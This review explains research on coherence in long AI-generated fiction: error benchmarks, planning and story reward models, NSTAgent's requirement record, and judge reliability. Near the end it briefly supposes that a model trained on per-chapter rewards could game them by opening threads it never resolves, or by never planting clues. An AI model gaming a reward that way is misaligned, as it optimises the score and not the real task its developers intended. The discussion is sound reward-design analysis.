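In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 21 writing systems 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model judge then listed the errors in each story, quoted the conflicting passages, and sorted the errors into 19 kinds, such as a wrong duration, a forgotten ability or a changed name. In one example, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone.

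The main score is error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories averaged 1,241 words and GPT-5's averaged 9,050. GPT-4o's error density was 0.71 and GPT-5's was 0.11.

Errors rose roughly in proportion to story length. They rose more slowly than the number of opportunities for error, perhaps because a later chapter involves only a few of the earlier facts.

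### A reward for planning the next chapter

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) train a model to plan the next chapter of a published book, and reward it if the plan makes the real chapter easier to predict.

The planner receives a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the earlier chapters, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this information, *x*, and ends with a detailed plan, *p*. A second model, the generator, is a copy of the planner from before training and never changes. The reward takes four steps:

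1. Measure how well the generator predicts the real next chapter *c* from *x* alone. The measure is perplexity (PPL), roughly the number of equally likely tokens the generator is choosing between at each point.
2. Measure it again with the plan added.
3. Calculate the improvement in per cent:

$$I = \left(1-\frac{\text{PPL}(c\mid x,p)}{\text{PPL}(c\mid x)}\right)\times 100$$

4. Turn the improvement into a reward. Below 0.05% the reward is 0, from there to 1% it is 0.5, from 1% to 2% it is 0.9, and from 2% upwards it is 1.

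If the plan reduces perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5% and the reward is 0.9. These thresholds are small, but the improvement applies to every token. A 2% reduction makes a 2,000-token chapter more than 10¹⁷ times as likely.

Gurung and Lapata trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. People who work in creative writing then compared chapters written for stories from four other books. The estimated probability that a reader preferred a chapter written from the trained model's plan to one written without a plan was 76.5%. It was about 80% for creativity and language, but only 52.9% for plot and 46.7% for characters. The plot question asked whether events move the story forward logically, and the character question asked whether the characters are believable and consistent, so the method helped least with the qualities closest to coherence.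 These figures are rough because each comes from about 20 comparisons.

The reward has one advantage over a judge who reads a single chapter, because it draws on the author's knowledge of where the story is going. Suppose an author had the aunt lock a drawer in chapter three because chapter thirty would need it. A plan that mentions the drawer makes the real chapter three more likely, so it earns its reward immediately.

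Only the author's own continuation counts as right, so a plan for an equally good but different chapter may earn nothing. Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity had a correlation of 0.33 with readers' choices, so it is a usable but weak substitute for their judgement.

### Reward models for stories

Without an author's version to predict, the reward has to come from judgements of quality. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng et al., 2026) tested how well existing models judge whole short stories. The test has 1,133 groups of four stories on the same premise. In some groups, language models chose the best story and people checked the choice; in the others, people chose it alone. GPT-4o, the best of the existing models tested, picked the right story in 66.3% of groups, where guessing would give 25%. The paper's own reward model, trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, reached 75.0% overall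 and 77.5% in the groups where coherence most distinguished the best story from the others.

Existing reward models did much worse when the best story was by a human. A language model trained on their scores would probably learn to sound less like a person. To correct this, Xia and colleagues tried training a reward model to prefer human stories to machine ones, but it picked the best story in less than 30% of sets, apparently because it had learned to recognize machine prose instead of good stories.

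They therefore made the differences subtler. For about 30,000 pairs, a language model rewrote a human-written story to introduce a fault, such as an ending that no longer follows from the plot. Replacing these pairs with ordinary ones lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%, more than replacing either of the other special kinds of pair. The finished model may still treat a lively rhythm as a sign of quality, since the stories it selects contain more very short and very long sentences than the reference stories do.

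*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that compares two continuations of the same story. It reads the character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of the next part, then writes an analysis and picks the better continuation. Its choices matched those of professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, versus 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for a conventional reward model that outputs only a score. People preferred stories from a writing model trained with this reward to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons, and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. The training excerpts were at most 2,000 characters long. At that length, the reward model can catch contradictions of the supplied plot or profiles, but not of details they leave out.

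Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, reward planning directly. A story earns 2 points if the judge prefers it to another attempt at the same prompt and −2 if not, and a long story loses 5 points if the model wrote it without an outline. A long story that wins without an outline therefore scores −3, which is lower than the −2 for one that loses with an outline. But the judge never sees the outline, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the story follows it.

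### A record of what the story still owes

Wan and Chen leave the model as it is and change what it reads. Their system, NSTAgent, writes an outline of the whole book, which then stays fixed, and works through it one chapter at a time. The prompt for each chapter contains no earlier chapters. It contains the outline and a record with three parts:

- Characters: where each one is, what they want, know and own, how they stand with the others, and what condition they are in. A new entry replaces the old one.
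- Past events: completed events that the outline doesn't mention and that may matter later.
- Future requirements: whatever the story has yet to deliver, such as the payoff of a planted clue, the answer to a question or a promised confrontation.

After each chapter, the model updates the record. The list of requirements *F* changes as follows:

$$F_t = (F_{t-1} \cup \text{added}_t) \setminus \text{resolved}_t$$

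This is much like an assistant's record of its promises, except that these promises are made to the reader. The model can also search or reread earlier chapters and correct mistakes in them.

The model adds notes to a record as it writes, so no designer has to list them beforehand. When the aunt locks the drawer, the model can note that somebody must open it, then remove the note when somebody does in chapter thirty. If the record lacks a detail that seemed unimportant at the time, the model has to search the text for it. In one story of 110,700 words, the final record was 18,500 words long, about a sixth of the text.

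In 10,000-word stories, the benefit of NSTAgent depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge found 6.4 contradictions per 10,000 words when the model used NSTAgent, 9.3 when it wrote the whole story in one go, and 9.2 when it kept a rolling summary that it rewrote after every chapter. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 6.8, 8.0 and 6.7, so NSTAgent had no advantage over the summary. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can fit most of what matters in a story this short into a summary.

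These densities are far above the 0.1 to 3.7 reported in *Lost in Stories*, but the figures are not comparable because the two studies used different judges and instructions.

### Judges miss contradictions in long texts

Wan and Chen had to change the measure before applying it to longer stories. Given complete stories by an earlier version of their system, a judge flagged an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The longest stories were five times as long as the shortest but had only two and a half times as many flagged contradictions.

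Wan and Chen's stricter count, which includes each kind of error at most once per story, made the effect look even larger. On this count, density fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. They attribute the fall to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in such a long text, rather than to better writing. Some of the fall comes from the counting method, because even the longest story can contain only 19 kinds of error. But the density of individual contradictions fell too, by 26% and then 31%.

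To fix this, they keep the part that the judge has to check at about 10,000 words by inserting a marker before the last few chapters (the last 4 of 40 in a 100,000-word story). The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two clashing passages comes after the marker.

The judge still has to detect that a date in chapter 38 contradicts one in chapter 2. Wan and Chen tested this by planting 120 contradictions in finished stories, with up to 101,000 words between the two statements. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected all of them. In an earlier test, a weaker judge detected 93% of contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words, but only 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words.

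The planted statements were blunt, so the test is poor evidence that the judge finds subtle contradictions. Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of consistent statements, and the judge reported 6 of them as the kind of contradiction being tested. It reported each real contradiction under an average of about four kinds. The densities are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for counting mistakes.

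Another weakness of the window is that it covers only the end of a long book, while *Lost in Stories* found that errors tend to appear around the middle. In a 10,000-word story, it covers everything, including the opening chapters, which have little before them to contradict. Density should therefore be higher at 20,000 words than at 10,000, even if the model is equally good at staying consistent at both lengths.

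People don't always agree on what a contradiction is, either. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (Liu, Muston and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated 200 very short stories. In one, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks around for something else he can afford. One annotator called this impossible, since he can't afford anything. Another assumed that Evan had forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his everyday cash. On average, an annotator's ratings of whether the stories were logical correlated at only 0.24 with the median of the other two annotators' ratings.

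### Up to 100,000 words

With the fixed window, Wan and Chen compared their record with the rolling summary at four lengths. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Story length in words | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
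| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The record's advantage with GPT-5.6 Luna appears at 20,000 words and grows with length. Ratings of writing quality stayed about the same or rose slightly. A 100,000-word story by DeepSeek cost $1.32 with the record and $1.39 with the summary. One language model, with no human readers, made all these judgements, and it belongs to the same family as one of the two models that wrote the stories.

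Each time a summary is rewritten, a fact can change. In one story, the plot depends on a videotape that gives false memories to anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter. Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later gives the year as "approximately 1963", and by chapter 38 her date of birth is 6 February 1963. NSTAgent also rewrites its entry for a character, but in its version of the story the entry kept the year Dr Vale had given.

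It can also preserve mistakes. In a horror story, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in chapter 4. The model recorded the new name, and the story never used the old one again. The system doesn't check new entries against the earlier text unless the model starts a check. The model could have used its correction tool, but the two models used that tool between 0.1 and 2.3 times per story on average.

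Looking things up in the text seems to matter about as much as keeping the record. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, removing the record raised the density from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing only the tools for searching, rereading and correcting raised it to 9.8.

### Rewarding one chapter at a time

In an appendix, Wan and Chen combine the record with a reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write chapters with NSTAgent. In each training episode, the model took over a story after at most nine chapters, wrote one more and updated the record. It received

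$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{C+Q}{2} + \frac{1}{2}S$$

where *C* is the chapter's consistency with earlier chapters, *Q* is its writing quality and *S* is the accuracy of the update. Three judges score these from 0 to 1. The reward is 0 if the chapter misses its target length by more than 20% or the model doesn't complete all the steps.

The update counts for half of the reward and consistency for only a quarter. Under the judge's instructions, a chapter with an explicit contradiction gets at most 4 out of 10 for consistency. Such a chapter, with *C* = 0.4, *Q* = 0.8 and a perfect update, still gets a reward of 0.80. An equally well-written chapter with perfect consistency and an update worth 0.6 gets 0.75. The weighting is defensible because a false entry may mislead every later chapter, but the size of the weight is the designers' guess.

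After 48 training steps, the density of contradictions in 10,000-word stories fell from 15.6 to 12.1, though it was above its starting level after 16 steps. Writing quality rose from 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10. These results come from one training run and 20 prompts. They suggest that the reward can teach a small model something, but the researchers didn't test it on longer stories.

A chapter reward can depend on anything the story has already settled, but not on what later chapters will do. The judges can detect that a dead character is talking, or that the model has crossed off a requirement it hasn't met. But suppose chapter three introduces the locked drawer and the model correctly records that somebody must open it. The update deserves a high score. If the drawer never comes up again, that score stays the same, and the reward includes no penalty for leaving the requirement open. A model could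 start a new thread in every chapter, finish none of them and still keep an accurate record. Each training episode ends with the chapter, so training gives no weight to the rest of the book, much like training a chatbot on single replies.

A designer could penalize the model at the end of the book for every requirement still open. As with promises, the designer would also have to reward payoffs according to their importance, or the model would learn never to plant a clue.

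### Events that complete one another

Most of the 19 kinds of error are inconsistencies between two passages. Only a few concern how one event contributes to another, chiefly abandoned plot elements and causeless effects. A four-hundred-page novel in which a man repeatedly gets up, eats breakfast and goes to work could therefore have an error density of 0.

Future requirements ought to prevent abandoned plot elements. With DeepSeek, stories of every length had fewer of them when written with the record than with the summary. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, the judge found roughly two per 100,000-word book with either method. For that model, the record's advantage in long stories came almost entirely from avoiding contradictions.

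Liu and colleagues come closest to rewarding completion itself. They use the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov's account of narrative, in which a stable situation is disrupted, someone recognizes the disruption and tries to repair it, and a new stable situation results. The stages depend on one another, since an attempt at repair requires a disruption. The score is the number of different stages in the story plus one, up to a maximum of 5, but a story without a disruption gets 1.

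The models received a five-sentence story whose second sentence had been changed, and had to write a new ending. The reward was a language model's estimate of the stage score. A different judge then rated each story from 1 to 3 on logic, how well the events connect, and completeness, and the lowest of the three ratings was used as the story's quality score. Training with this reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's average quality from 2.08 to 2.55, while training it to imitate human endings raised it to 2.26. Human endings scored 2.81. In a blind comparison, one of the researchers preferred the reward-trained model's stories to the imitation-trained model's 72% of the time.

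Rewarding the stages improved one kind of coherence much more than the other. Llama's rating for connected events rose from 2.39 to 2.86, but its rating for logic rose only from 2.74 to 2.79. The imitator often had the opposite problem from the breakfast novel, writing complete plots that didn't make sense. In one story, Kimmy is on her way to Paris when her plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The imitator then copied the original ending, in which she and her classmates go shopping and see the sights. The judge gave this story full marks for completeness and the lowest mark for logic.

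A judge can easily consider five sentences at once. In a novel, the disruption and the new stability may be three hundred pages apart, and the judge would have to find both before deciding whether the new stability resolves the disruption.

Even then, an ending can close a plot thread without completing it. Velleman's struggling politician may finally win an election, or he may win the lottery and retire. If the record included the requirement "his years of struggle must come to an end", the model could mark that requirement as met in either case.
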